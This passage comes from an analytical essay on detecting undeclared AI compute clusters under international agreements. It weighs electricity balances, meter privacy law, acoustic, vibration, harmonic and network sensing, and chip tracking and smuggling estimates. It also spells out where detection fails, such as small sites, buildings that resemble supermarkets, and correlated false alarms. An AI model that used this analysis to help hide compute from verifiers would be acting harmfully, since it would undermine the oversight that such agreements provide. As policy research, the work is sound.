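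| | Stolen electricity | Paying customer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer supplies | 296 kW | 296 kW |
| Customers' meters record | 190 kW | 290 kW |
| Expected losses | 6 kW | 6 kW |
| Unexplained | 100 kW | 0 kW |

The load is the same size in both columns, but only theft leaves a gap. The method doesn't depend on what the electricity is for, so it detects theft equally well at a mine, a cannabis farm or a bakery, but it can't find any customer who pays.

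Energy balances have limits even for detecting theft. Shakoor explains that the utility needs a reference meter on the supply line and a smart meter for every customer, all with synchronized clocks. The balance also becomes less sensitive when the utility measures farther from the customer. Suppose a utility measures only at the start of an 8.2 MW distribution line, and its estimate of normal losses could be wrong by 2 percent of the total. With that 164 kW uncertainty, the load from 18 mining machines would be too small to detect. This may partly explain how a mine like the one in Pathum Thani could run for two years.

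Closer measurement reduces the problem. Malaysia's main electricity company, TNB, is installing smart meters at distribution substations for this purpose, according to the crypto news site HODL FM. In *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) match changes in the gap over time to individual customers' meter readings. A customer whose recorded use moves with the gap may have tampered with the meter. The researchers also search for unusual patterns of electricity use, and they tested both methods on Irish smart-meter data. Honest customers do not add to the gap, so the first method does not help find them.

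Utilities have paid for these tools because theft costs them money. Greentech Media's *Pot Growers Costing Canada $500 Million in Power Theft* reported that BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, estimated that cannabis farms cost its customers about $100 million a year. BC Hydro expected savings from reduced theft to cover about half the cost of its smart meters. A utility has no similar reason to investigate a customer who uses a lot of electricity and pays for all of it.

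AI operators also have less to gain than crypto miners from stealing electricity, relative to the value of the hardware they would be risking. Thai officials valued the mining equipment in Samut Sakhon at around 200 million baht, and by the governor's figure, a year of electricity for it would have cost more than that. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000. Running and cooling them for a year takes about 175,000 kWh, which costs roughly $23,000 at 13 cents per kWh, or less than 5 percent of the price of the chips.

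Some miners with working meters are caught. In the Russian region of Irkutsk, officials look for home miners by their electricity use and changes in load, then send an inspector to the apartment. The owner gets a new bill at the business rate or faces legal action, according to ForkLog's *Russia Begins Identifying 'Home' Miners for Liability*. These miners paid for their electricity at a subsidised household rate, but their consumption did not fit a household contract, a mismatch that a cluster on an ordinary commercial contract would avoid.

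In Dagestan, also in Russia, power companies tested whether a load came from mining. After people in two villages complained of frequent power cuts, the companies worked with internet providers to briefly cut off the villages' internet access, and demand fell by 3.2 MW. The companies attributed the drop to about 900 mining machines, or 3.6 kW each, in villages with fewer than 900 families (figures from CryptoRank). Miners need a connection to earn anything, so the drop was good evidence of mining. An AI cluster that answers outside users would probably also draw less power when disconnected, but a training run can continue without the internet. The test also interrupts everyone else's connection, so a utility seems unlikely to use it across a city.

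The raids are therefore encouraging evidence that a utility can find unmetered loads, at least eventually, but weak evidence that it could find an AI cluster with a normal account.

### How many mines nobody found

A long list of raids doesn't show that detection works unless we also know how many illegal mines exist. According to HODL FM, Malaysia's electricity utility, TNB, recorded an average of 2,303 cases of crypto-related electricity theft a year between 2020 and 2024, or about 11,500 in total. That would be about 96% of the illegal mines if Malaysia had 12,000 in those years, but less than 12% if it had 100,000. The number of cases also rises when the police try harder or neighbours report more.

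The running times in the table have a similar bias. They include only mines that someone found, so a mine that has run undetected for five years is missing. The average time before discovery for all mines could be much longer than one or two years.

Ecologists face this problem when they count animals, and their solution could work here. Suppose a utility's meter search finds 40 mines, an independent police search finds 30, and 6 mines are on both lists. The police found 6 of the utility's 40, or 15 percent, so their 30 finds are probably about 15 percent of the total:

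30 ÷ 0.15 = 200 mines

The two searches found 64 different mines between them, which leaves about 136 that neither found. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If both tend to find the largest mines, their lists overlap more than those of independent searches would, and the true number missed is higher. Verification bodies could run the same calculation for AI clusters if two teams searched one region without sharing their results. The reports of the four raids don't contain the data needed to do this for mines.

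### Who may see the readings

An inspector can't use even a good screen without the data, and utilities don't hand it over easily. In late 2023, UC Berkeley's researchers asked California's three large investor-owned utilities for data through a state program for such requests, with approval from the university's ethics board. By October 2025, only PG&E had supplied the data, and it was anonymous, without the names and addresses an inspector would need.

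The leading American court decision on smart meters is *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). The Illinois city, which owns its electric utility, installed meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes, and a group of residents sued. A federal appeals court ruled that collecting the readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment because the readings can reveal when people are at home and what they are doing there. The court drew on *Kyllo*, the Supreme Court's thermal camera case.

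The court still ruled for the city, finding the warrantless search reasonable because the city collected the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone. It warned that it might rule differently if the city took readings more often, or if the police and other officials outside the utility could get them more easily.

A government that searched meter data for undeclared AI clusters would be using it for enforcement, which is much closer to what the court warned about. The case has limited reach because it concerned homes and a city-owned utility. Businesses generally have weaker privacy rights, and the Fourth Amendment does not directly restrict a private company that reads its own meters. Whether officials could demand such a company's records in bulk is a separate question.

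State law can be stricter. For years, Sacramento's public utility helped police look for cannabis growers by giving them lists of all customers in a ZIP code who used more than a set amount of electricity. In 2025 a California court ruled that this violated a state law protecting the privacy of utility data. An AI agreement that relied on similar lists would probably need new legislation in places with such laws. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation protects people, not companies, so it would be less of an obstacle to screening business accounts, though other confidentiality rules may apply.

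As a compromise, utilities could run the screen themselves and pass on only the customers it flags. That would protect most homes and offices, but inspectors would still receive data on a great many businesses that had done nothing wrong.

Access to detailed electricity records in another country depends on that country's government. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among the methods a state can use without another state's consent, either by spying on grid data or by using devices that measure grid activity. The paper adds that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations, and that smaller ones may need more precise monitoring. Interval readings for individual buildings would provide that precision, but a utility normally holds them, and a government that does not want inspections can order it not to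 share them. Electricity that a site generates for itself may not appear in the utility's records.

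## Sound, vibration, electrical noise and network traffic near the building

Sensors close to a building can pick up fan noise, ground vibration, disturbances on the power line and data on the internet connection, none of which a satellite can detect. All four come from running equipment, but only some have features that could point to AI.

### Sound from servers and condensers

Decibels (dB) can measure either sound power, which is a machine's total acoustic output and is the same wherever the listener stands, or sound pressure, which is what a microphone records at one spot. On both scales, two identical machines are 3 dB louder than one, and ten are 10 dB louder. dBA gives more weight to the frequencies people hear best.

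GPU servers are loud. NVIDIA's *Sound Mitigation*, part of a design guide for large installations, lists the sound power of one DGX H100 as 98.7 dB with its fans at 80 percent, and says it could reach 106 dB. Thirteen servers with their fans at 80 percent emit 109.8 dB. The guide's claim that a row of 32 is louder than a major rock concert is misleading, because it compares the servers' sound power with the sound pressure at a concert. One metre from a single server in the open, the sound pressure would be about 91 dB.

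Liquid-cooled servers are noisy too. Lenovo's *Environmental specifications* for a rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips give a sound pressure of up to 82.9 dB, and an estimated 92 dBA behind the rack. For a different GPU server, Lenovo lists 62.5 dBA when idle and 74.8 dBA in operation. Server fans speed up as the chips get hotter, so someone with a microphone in the room could tell that the machines are working hard, but not what they are computing.

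Most of this noise stays indoors. A masonry wall that blocks 45 dB would reduce the thirteen servers' 109.8 dB to roughly 65 dB outside, while a thin metal wall that blocks 25 dB would leave about 85 dB. The outdoor condenser is often louder than the server noise that gets through either wall. Vertiv's (2025) manual for computer-room condensers lists sound power from 78 to 92 dBA at full fan speed. The two-fan MCL110 can reject about 110 kW of heat, judging by its model number, so it would suit a 100 kW cluster.

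The next table compares this condenser with ordinary commercial air conditioners, with figures from Lennox's *Expanded Sound Data (R-454B)* (2026), Daikin's *25 Ton Gas/Electric Direct Drive 3 Phase 460V* and a Ruud specification sheet. A 100 kW cluster needs about 22 tons of cooling for its servers.

| Outdoor unit | Usual purpose | Sound rating |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv MCL110 | Computer rooms | 89 dBA |
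| Lennox split unit, 20 tons | Shops and offices | 89 dBA |
| Ruud packaged unit, 25 tons | Shops and offices | 88 dB |
| Daikin packaged unit, 25 tons | Shops and offices | 91.3 dB |
| Lennox rooftop units, 25 to 30 tons | Shops and offices | 95 dBA |

A condenser's loudness therefore does not indicate whether it cools computers. Identifying the model may not help much either, because Vertiv's *Liebert MC Microchannel Outdoor Condenser* page recommends a similar product for banks, schools, healthcare and retail as well as data centers.

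### How far the sound carries

Sound from a small source spreads over a larger and larger area, so its pressure falls by 6 dB each time the distance doubles. For a machine on open, flat ground:

sound pressure = sound power − 8 − 20 × log₁₀(distance in metres)

At 10 metres, the MCL110 produces 89 − 8 − 20 = 61 dBA. The next table gives levels at greater distances and lower fan speeds, using Vertiv's sound power of 82 dBA at 80 percent speed and 68 dBA at 50 percent. The last column is for a 1 MW site, modelled as ten of these condensers close together.

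| Distance | Full speed | 80% speed | 50% speed | Ten condensers, full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 61 dBA | 54 dBA | 40 dBA | 71 dBA |
| 20 m | 55 dBA | 48 dBA | 34 dBA | 65 dBA |
| 40 m | 49 dBA | 42 dBA | 28 dBA | 59 dBA |
| 80 m | 43 dBA | 36 dBA | 22 dBA | 53 dBA |
| 160 m | 37 dBA | 30 dBA | 16 dBA | 47 dBA |

If the city's background noise is 55 dBA by day and 45 dBA at night, the noise from one condenser at full speed falls to the background level at about 20 metres by day and 63 metres at night. For ten condensers, these distances are 63 and 200 metres. Next to a busy street, which NVIDIA puts at 70 dBA, the noise from a single condenser would fall to the level of the traffic at 3.5 metres from the condenser.

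A quiet night helps a listener less than expected, because the condenser's fans slow down in cool air. At half speed, the single unit's noise falls to the 45 dBA background level within 6 metres. Software can pick out a steady fan tone below the background, which would extend the detection range somewhat. The tone's pitch depends on the number of blades and how fast they turn, so it might identify the fan, but a supermarket could have the same fan.

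Noise complaints about crypto mines mostly concern much larger sites. A mine near Granbury, Texas, draws 300 MW and has had thousands of cooling fans, according to The Texas Tribune's *Power plant expansion tied to Bitcoin mining faces backlash* (2024). Hood County News (2024) reported that a July 2024 survey published by the mine's owner, MARA, found 43 to 63 dB around the site. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that a county-funded study in October 2024 measured about 60 dB close to the mine and 35 to 53 dB in neighbourhoods within a mile. Residents' meters showed almost 85 dB. The company that did the county's study could not confirm that the mine was operating normally at the time.

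A 100 kW mine would draw 3,000 times less power. With proportionally fewer fans, it would be 35 dB quieter at the same distance, so the highest neighbourhood reading would drop from 53 dB to 18 dB, quieter than a whisper. MARA says it has replaced 67 percent of the fans with liquid cooling. If only a third of the fans were running during the study, the reading for a 100 kW mine would be about 23 dB, still far below a city's background noise.

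### Vibration

Compressors, pumps and large fans are never perfectly balanced, so they shake slightly with every turn. A motor running at 1,750 revolutions per minute vibrates at about 29 hertz (cycles per second), often with weaker vibration at multiples of that frequency. Some of this vibration passes through the machine's supports and pipes into the building and then the ground. Server fans are much smaller, and little of their vibration gets past the rack and the floor.

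Supermarkets, cold stores, hospitals and large offices all have compressors or big ventilation fans, many of which run through the night. Installers usually put them on rubber or spring mounts to protect nearby people and structures. Vertiv's maintenance checklist, for example, includes checking that the refrigerant pipes have vibration isolation. The vibration that reaches the ground is therefore weak even when nobody is trying to hide it, and it mixes with vibration from traffic, trains and lifts.

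Geophysical MASINT (measurement and signature intelligence) uses physical traces such as ground motion and sound to study a site. Koopmanschap and Barten include vibration from compressors and fans among these traces, and think the method is most useful for underground facilities, which cameras cannot see. They say the sensors must be near the suspected facility but give no measurements or distances. For a 100 kW site in a city, a sensor would probably have to be on the building or within a few tens of metres of it.

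Reports from Granbury are weak evidence that ground vibration carries farther. According to TIME, some residents told a meeting that vibrations rattled their windows, but low-frequency sound in the air can also rattle windows. Nobody at the meeting presented ground measurements, and the mine is thousands of times larger than a 100 kW cluster. Even a clear vibration record would show only that machinery is turning.

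### Harmonics and power swings

The voltage on an American power line rises and falls 60 times a second in a smooth wave. A simple heater draws current in the same shape, but many electronic devices draw it unevenly. Engineers describe the distorted current as the original 60-hertz wave plus smaller waves at multiples of that frequency, such as 180 and 300 hertz, which they call harmonics. The usual summary is total harmonic distortion:

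THD = √(I₂² + I₃² + I₄² + …) ÷ I₁

I₁ is the current at 60 hertz, and I₂, I₃ and so on are the currents at two, three and more times that frequency.

*A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) traces harmonics in data centers to server power supplies, backup-battery equipment, variable-speed cooling drives and smaller electronics. It cites measurements of distorted current and voltage at distribution points in data centers. It adds that what can be measured depends on where the instrument is placed, and that total harmonic distortion (THD) alone is not enough to determine whether a site complies with the rules or is damaging equipment. Neighbours might care because, according to *Certificates without Electrons* (2026), distorted voltage can make household appliances work badly or wear out sooner.

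A single 100 kW cluster would hardly change the distortion on a shared line. It draws about 4.9 amps from a 12,470-volt distribution line. Suppose the other customers draw 300 amps with a THD of 5 percent, and the cluster has a much worse THD of 15 percent. Even if all the harmonics add up perfectly, which they rarely do, the total is:

(300 × 5% + 4.9 × 15%) ÷ 304.9 ≈ 5.2%

The change from 5.0 to 5.2 percent would be hard to distinguish from normal daily variation. On a transformer that serves the cluster and only 190 kW of other load, the same calculation gives up to 8.4 percent, which a power-quality meter would easily record. The sensor therefore has to be on the building's own supply or on the same transformer. Even there, LED lighting, office computers, car chargers and variable-speed motors also produce harmonics.

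Rapid power swings are a better clue to AI because training repeats the same cycle for hours or days. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) discusses these swings as a risk to grid stability, a concern about very large sites. At the earlier upper limit of 667 watts per chip, the power draw of the 80 H100s in a 100 kW cluster would swing by 53 kW. That is under 1 percent of the load on the distribution line in this example, but 18 percent of the load on the transformer.

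A recorder on the building's supply could measure a swing that large. Lifts and air conditioners also cause sudden jumps, but rarely at even intervals of a few seconds for days on end. Welding machines and moulding presses can produce that pattern, so it is stronger evidence of AI work in an office block than on an industrial estate. Some AI work, such as answering separate users, lacks these regular swings and can't be detected this way.

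*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that identifying a chip's work from its power use is likely to be difficult when a well-resourced state may be trying to mislead inspectors. The method is more promising if inspectors get temporary access to the code, because they can then record examples of known work for comparison.

### Network traffic

Chips that train one model together must repeatedly exchange corrections to its parameters, called gradients. If a model has 70 billion parameters and each gradient takes two bytes, one full set is 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. According to NVIDIA, a DGX H100 server has eight network ports for links to other servers, each carrying up to 400 gigabits per second. The server could send the set in 0.35 seconds using all eight. An office internet line of 1 gigabit per second would take almost 19 minutes, and a training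 run needs thousands of these exchanges.

The heavy traffic therefore stays on short cables inside the cluster, where an outside observer cannot see it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the external traffic to be modest and occasional, consisting of incoming training data, software updates, and outgoing saved copies of the model. A trillion tokens of text take up about 4 terabytes, which the office line could download in nine hours. A film studio or a company that backs up its files online may move as much. Training spread over several sites is an exception because the sites must exchange updates over outside connections, though compression can make the updates much smaller.

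Running a model for users needs little bandwidth because text is compact. Suppose 1,000 people are receiving answers at the same moment, each at 20 tokens per second. A token is about 4 bytes of text, so the words themselves need:

1,000 users × 20 tokens × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 640,000 bits per second, or 0.64 megabits per second

Actual traffic is heavier because many services send each token in its own message, with addresses and formatting attached. At 250 bytes per message, the total is 40 megabits per second, about as much as eight high-definition video streams. Images, video and large files would need much more.

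*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using this gap at sites that inspectors already know. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but an outside connection only fast enough to carry tokens. The chips could still serve users, but they could not be used efficiently in a training run with chips elsewhere.

To monitor a building's network traffic, an observer needs access to its internet connection, either at the line or at the provider, so the sensor's distance from the building hardly matters. Encryption hides the content of messages but usually not their size, timing or destination. Many streams of small, evenly timed messages leaving a building would suggest a text-generation service, whereas an office whose staff use chatbots mostly receives such streams. This pattern could identify a cluster that serves outside users,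 but one that trains models or serves people in the same building might produce no unusual traffic.

### Confirming a suspicion and searching a city

Koopmanschap and Barten, citing a primer from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, call geophysical sensing "a confirmation tool, not a search tool". The short range of sound supports the point about searching. A microphone with a range of 63 metres covers about 12,500 square metres, so a metropolitan region of 10,000 square kilometres would need about 800,000 microphones, even on a quiet night with condensers at full speed.

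Mounting a microphone on a car would partly overcome its limited range. If the region has 20,000 kilometres of streets, a car at 20 kilometres an hour could drive them all in 1,000 hours. It would miss many rooftops and courtyards, but the larger problem is that it would detect a very large number of air conditioners, and no one could tell from the sound which few cool AI servers.

Sound and vibration are too weak as evidence to confirm that a building contains a cluster. Suppose other evidence gives a building a 10 percent chance of containing one. An inspector then hears cooling fans late at night, as they would at 95 percent of clusters and 60 percent of the other suspected buildings. The probability rises only to 15 percent. If the inspector instead records a regular power swing on the building's own supply, and half of clusters but only 2 percent of the other buildings have one, the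 probability rises to 74 percent. These percentages are illustrative, but they show that a signal is much stronger evidence when it is rare in ordinary buildings. Silence can also be useful evidence. If a building's electricity bill suggests 100 kW of computing but no cooling equipment is running, the inspector has a reason to doubt that the electricity is powering computers.

Network traffic and electrical noise fit the distinction less well because an internet provider can compare all its customers from one place. A utility could do the same if it had fast recorders at every transformer or customer, but ordinary 15-minute meters don't record harmonics or rapid power swings. Such searches would need the companies' cooperation and would still miss clusters that serve no outside users and draw steady power.

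## How the methods combine, and what their limits mean for AI agreements

Photographs, thermal images, electricity records and sound each flag far more ordinary buildings than clusters. Combining several methods shortens the list of buildings to inspect, but by less if the methods wrongly flag the same ones.

### False alarms from one test and from two

Suppose a country has 300,000 candidate buildings, somewhat more than the number of American buildings that use as much electricity as a 100 kW cluster. Ten of them contain undeclared clusters. A test flags 95 percent of the clusters and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings:

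299,990 × 0.01 ≈ 3,000 false alarms

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 clusters found, on average

Only about one flagged building in 317 contains a cluster. To cut false alarms to 100, the test would have to flag no more than one ordinary building in 3,000.

The inspector then applies a second test of the same quality to the flagged buildings. If the two tests' errors are independent, 30 false alarms and about 9 clusters remain, so the inspector finds a cluster on roughly one visit in four.

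The same calculation can be done with odds. Before any test, the odds that a given building contains a cluster are about 1 to 30,000. Each positive result multiplies them by 95, which is the 95 percent detection rate divided by the 1 percent false-alarm rate. After two positive results the odds are about 1 to 3.3, and after three they are 29 to 1 in favour.

If the second test instead also flags 30 percent of the first test's false alarms, about 900 ordinary buildings stay on the list. A positive second result then multiplies the odds that a building holds a cluster by only 3.2 (0.95 ÷ 0.30), so the second test loses most of its value.

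| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | Clusters left | Visits per cluster found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated errors) | 30 | 9 | 4 |
| 10% | 300 | 9 | 34 |
| 30% | 900 | 9 | 101 |
| 60% | 1,800 | 9 | 201 |

A team that inspects one building per working day, or 250 a year, would finish the first list in about two months. It would need more than three and a half years for the 30 percent list, and twelve years for the 3,000 false alarms from a single test.

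Requiring two positive results also increases the chance of missing a cluster. If misses are independent, the chance that both tests flag all ten clusters is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. Visiting every building flagged by either test would raise the chance of finding all ten to about 98 percent. But if false positives are also independent, the list would then contain almost 6,000 ordinary buildings.

### Buildings that fool both the camera and the meter

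Koopmanschap and Barten describe photographs and electricity records as independent, and conclude that combining them narrows the search more than either does alone. They also point out that a site that looks like a normal building may still have an unusual power draw, and vice versa. These points support different rules for flagging buildings. Flagging only buildings that are unusual in both sources narrows the search, but catching a site that looks normal in one source requires flagging any building that is unusual in either.

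The same building can cause a false alarm in both photographs and electricity records, even though the camera and the meter are separate instruments. At 1 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten give hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices as examples of buildings with chillers like a cluster's. Their examples of buildings with a similar steady load are hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges. So of the four building types that resemble a cluster in photographs, electricity records would rule out only the offices.

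The overlap occurs because refrigeration and ventilation that run day and night produce a steady electrical load and also need equipment on the roof or beside the building.

A simple model gives the 30 percent figure. Suppose all 3,000 false alarms come from a group of 10,000 supermarkets and hospitals, and each test flags 30 percent of that group. Within the group, let the two tests err independently. The number that fail both is:

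10,000 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 900

Across all 300,000 buildings, each test still has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 30 false alarms, but to find the real number, researchers would have to run both tests on the same sample of ordinary buildings and count how many fail both. None of the searches described earlier did this.

The overlap is probably higher than 30 percent for clusters of around 100 kW. Most of the roughly 100,000 American buildings that use that much electricity around the clock also have visible cooling equipment, so photographs would rule out few of them.

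False alarms are much easier to handle near 1 MW, even with tests no better than before, because far fewer buildings use that much electricity. Perhaps 10,000 American buildings use as much as a 1 MW cluster. A test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 100 of them, and a second test that also flags 30 percent of those would leave 30. One team could visit all 30 in six weeks.

Chip sales records would make a better second test, because they don't depend on heat or electricity and a supermarket has little reason to buy AI accelerators. Suppose only one in 1,000 of the ordinary buildings that the first test flags belongs to a company with a record of buying accelerators, and that sales records identify the owners of 60 percent of the clusters. Checking the records would then cut the false alarms from 3,000 to 3 and keep 5.7 of the 9.5 clusters that the first test flagged. The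 final list would have about nine buildings, but it would miss about four of the ten clusters. Both rates are invented, and the second depends on how well somebody has tracked the chips.

### Three problems that an agreement has to solve

Chip tracking is one part of the framework Koopmanschap and Barten published in July 2026. They start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. This principle leads to three sub-problems.

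| Sub-problem | Solved when | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent escape from the control regime | No monitored site breaks the rules | Inspectors, cameras, checks on what the chips compute, switching chips off |
| Prevent uncontrolled resource acquisition | All new chips above the threshold go to monitored sites | Tracking chips from the factory, blocking transfers, stopping factories that nobody can track |
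| Detect hidden capacity | No site above the threshold is unknown | Satellites, electricity records, documents, informants |

Koopmanschap and Barten then look for the breaking point of each as the permitted cluster size shrinks.

Monitoring known sites has no obvious cluster size below which it stops working, because inspectors check each chip individually and can have the power cut if they can't tell what the chips are doing. A lower threshold means more sites to monitor and higher costs, but the method still works.

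Chip tracking is similar, because very few companies can make the parts. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An inspector at the factory can record a chip whether it is going to a cluster of 100 or 100,000. Control over factories would weaken if the threshold fell so low that simpler chips were enough to break the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that even then, a secret factory would be bigger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

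Searchers have to find hidden capacity at sites that nobody has told them about, and both the physical traces and the paper trail get weaker as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first.

The eight proposals compared put less effort into finding hidden capacity than into the other two tasks, and two have no measure for it. One of those two is Aguirre's, under which licences would start at about 1,000 H100s. Seven proposals include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, six include satellites, and five include protection for whistleblowers.

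The ranking seems right, but the comparison is somewhat uneven. For monitored sites and new chips, Koopmanschap and Barten describe a complete regime and assume that governments run it properly. For hidden sites, they rely mainly on what researchers have achieved with public information. They say they leave out legal and commercial obstacles and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. A chip-tracking system could fail for any of those reasons long before it reached a technical limit.

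### What they conclude at each size

The next table gives their findings for physical detection, using their rule of 1 kW per H100. The last column describes sites whose owners hide them.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Photographs | Electricity records | Nobody hides the site | Somebody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Reliable | Load stands out | Detectable | Hard to hide, but impossible to rule out |
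| 10,000 | 10 MW | Reliable | Load stands out, but factories and crypto mines match it | Mostly detectable | Impossible to rule out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | May fail | Hospitals, hotels and cold stores match it | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 100 kW | No distinguishing feature | No distinguishing feature | Close to infeasible | Harder still |

Concealment makes the most difference for the larger clusters in the upper rows. A site with 100 H100s already looks like an ordinary building, even if nobody has tried to hide it.

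Koopmanschap and Barten also use the roughly one million chips with no traceable owner as a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster. This bound is weak because it is ten times the largest size in the table.

The figure of 10,000 H100s rests on a single open study, Clymer's image classifier, so it indicates a size at which detection has worked, not necessarily the point at which it fails. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this limitation and also say that concealment is under-investigated.

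The argument that detection fails at 100 H100s is based on ordinary buildings having similar cooling equipment and electricity use, so it doesn't depend on the classifier. Evidence is scarcest for clusters between 1 and 10 MW. A country with good utility records might detect clusters of that size, but one that relies on satellites might miss them.

The figure will also grow as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that computing per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If satellites can only find sites of 10 MW or more, the largest site they might miss grows from 10,000 H100-equivalents to about 65,000 in four years (1.6⁴ ≈ 6.6). If algorithms also improve by the factor of three a year mentioned earlier, each of those H100-equivalents would be 81 times as useful after the same four years.

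Effective chip tracking would stop the first of these trends for hidden sites. An owner who can't get new chips has to keep using the ones in place when the agreement began, and the computing per watt of those chips doesn't improve.

### Chips that are already in circulation

This is part of Koopmanschap and Barten's broader argument for chip tracking. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, no new hidden capacity can appear, so searchers would need to find hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins.

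A single search is still hard if many chips have already gone missing. The best evidence on how many have is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The 90 percent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

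Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling. The first started with indictments and news reports of chips leaving legal supply chains, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles. Their medians were about 530,000 and 700,000.

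Both depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have noticed between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling, with a median of 25 percent. It bases this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The available evidence isn't enough to determine where in that range the true rate lies.

One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. That many H100s in a single cluster would draw about 250 to 380 kW during training, including cooling. So at least some of the chips probably went to buyers who could build only a sub-megawatt cluster, although a buyer may have placed several orders or already owned more chips.

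Smuggled chips wouldn't necessarily stay hidden under an AI agreement, however. Smuggling them broke American rules, but selling them inside China is legal. If China joined the agreement and wanted it to work, its government could order the owners to register, and so find the chips much more easily than American analysts could with satellite images. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore best read as evidence that the United States has lost track of hundreds of thousands of chips, not that every government has.

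Owners might also have a reason to register their chips. In a reply to readers, MIRI says its draft would let people keep their existing chips and run today's models on them, provided that inspectors can monitor the use. MIRI also expects a strong legal market in chips to continue, so registering would let owners keep a valuable asset they would otherwise risk losing.

Accounting can reveal missing chips the way a utility finds stolen electricity. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, describes a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The allegation that the other roughly 50,000 were diverted is unproven, and they may turn up elsewhere. Comparing the two counts revealed the gap without anyone having to recognise a building, but it didn't show where the missing chips were.

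Small gaps are harder to interpret. If a count of 136,000 chips could be off by 1 percent, it could miss 1,360 chips, enough for 13 clusters of 100. Losing track of just 0.01 percent of every 10 million new chips would leave 1,000 unaccounted for, enough for ten such clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten's argument that searchers need to look only once holds for large clusters even if tracking misses a few chips, but for clusters of 100 chips it requires almost perfect records.

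MIRI adds that hidden chips will wear out, although it knows of no good estimate of how fast. Suppose 10 percent fail each year. After five years 59 percent would still work. If algorithms also improved threefold each year and the owners could use the improvements, the remaining chips would be worth:

0.59 × 3⁵ ≈ 143 times the original capacity

Wear alone therefore can't solve the problem. At an annual failure rate of 10 percent, the hidden capacity would shrink only if algorithms improved by less than about 11 percent a year.

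### Why many small sites are easier to find than one

MIRI is more optimistic about enforcement than Koopmanschap and Barten. It describes the verification problem as "more blocked on political will rather than physical impossibility, at least for now". Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police work together to find chips, using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity data, inspections and informants. They consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive, specialised and needed by the thousands for frontier AI development.

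MIRI still expects some chips to escape monitoring. A member of its team guesses the number would be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.05 to 2.3 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total. That would be enough for 100 to 5,000 clusters of 100 H100s each, so governments could find "the vast majority" of chips, as MIRI claims, and still miss many small sites.

MIRI's disagreement with Koopmanschap and Barten is therefore narrower than it first appears. MIRI is mostly concerned with whether a secret project could gather enough chips to build superhuman AI, while Koopmanschap and Barten are concerned with whether any site above the threshold could stay hidden. A search that finds 98 percent of all chips might leave too few for such a project but still miss a site above the threshold.

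The many-sites argument appears in MIRI's April 2026 post on distributed training. MIRI expects a large run split up in this way to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. It relies on three measures to find them:

- chip consolidation, which means locating nearly all existing chips at the start and moving them to monitored sites
- rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers
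- challenge inspections, in which the United States or China can demand to see a particular site, or pick sites at random

Each additional site is another chance for something to go wrong. If the chance of discovering any one site is p, and discoveries are independent, the chance of discovering at least one of n sites is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of discovering a given site | 1 site | 100 sites | 10,000 sites |
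|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | almost certain |

Even a very poor search would probably find part of a network with 10,000 sites. MIRI argues that inspectors who find one site may find evidence there that leads to the rest. Sites in one network also share staff, suppliers and software, so the discoveries wouldn't be fully independent. That could make the first discovery less likely than the table indicates, and later ones more likely.

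None of this applies to an operator with one small site, whose chance of discovery stays in the first column. Few people know about such a site, too. Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it. If three people know, the chance of a report within two years is about 6 percent. If 500 know, it is more than 99.9 percent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates informants, leaks and official interviews as highly feasible within a year. That rating concerns how soon governments could use these methods, and a site with three staff would still have few possible sources.

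Punishment also deters less when discovery is unlikely. MIRI wants penalties that range from sanctions to the destruction of AI infrastructure, which might deter a government with a great deal to lose. An operator who weighs only expected value and expects a 1 percent chance of discovery would be deterred only by a penalty more than 99 times as large as the gain.

### How much one small site could do

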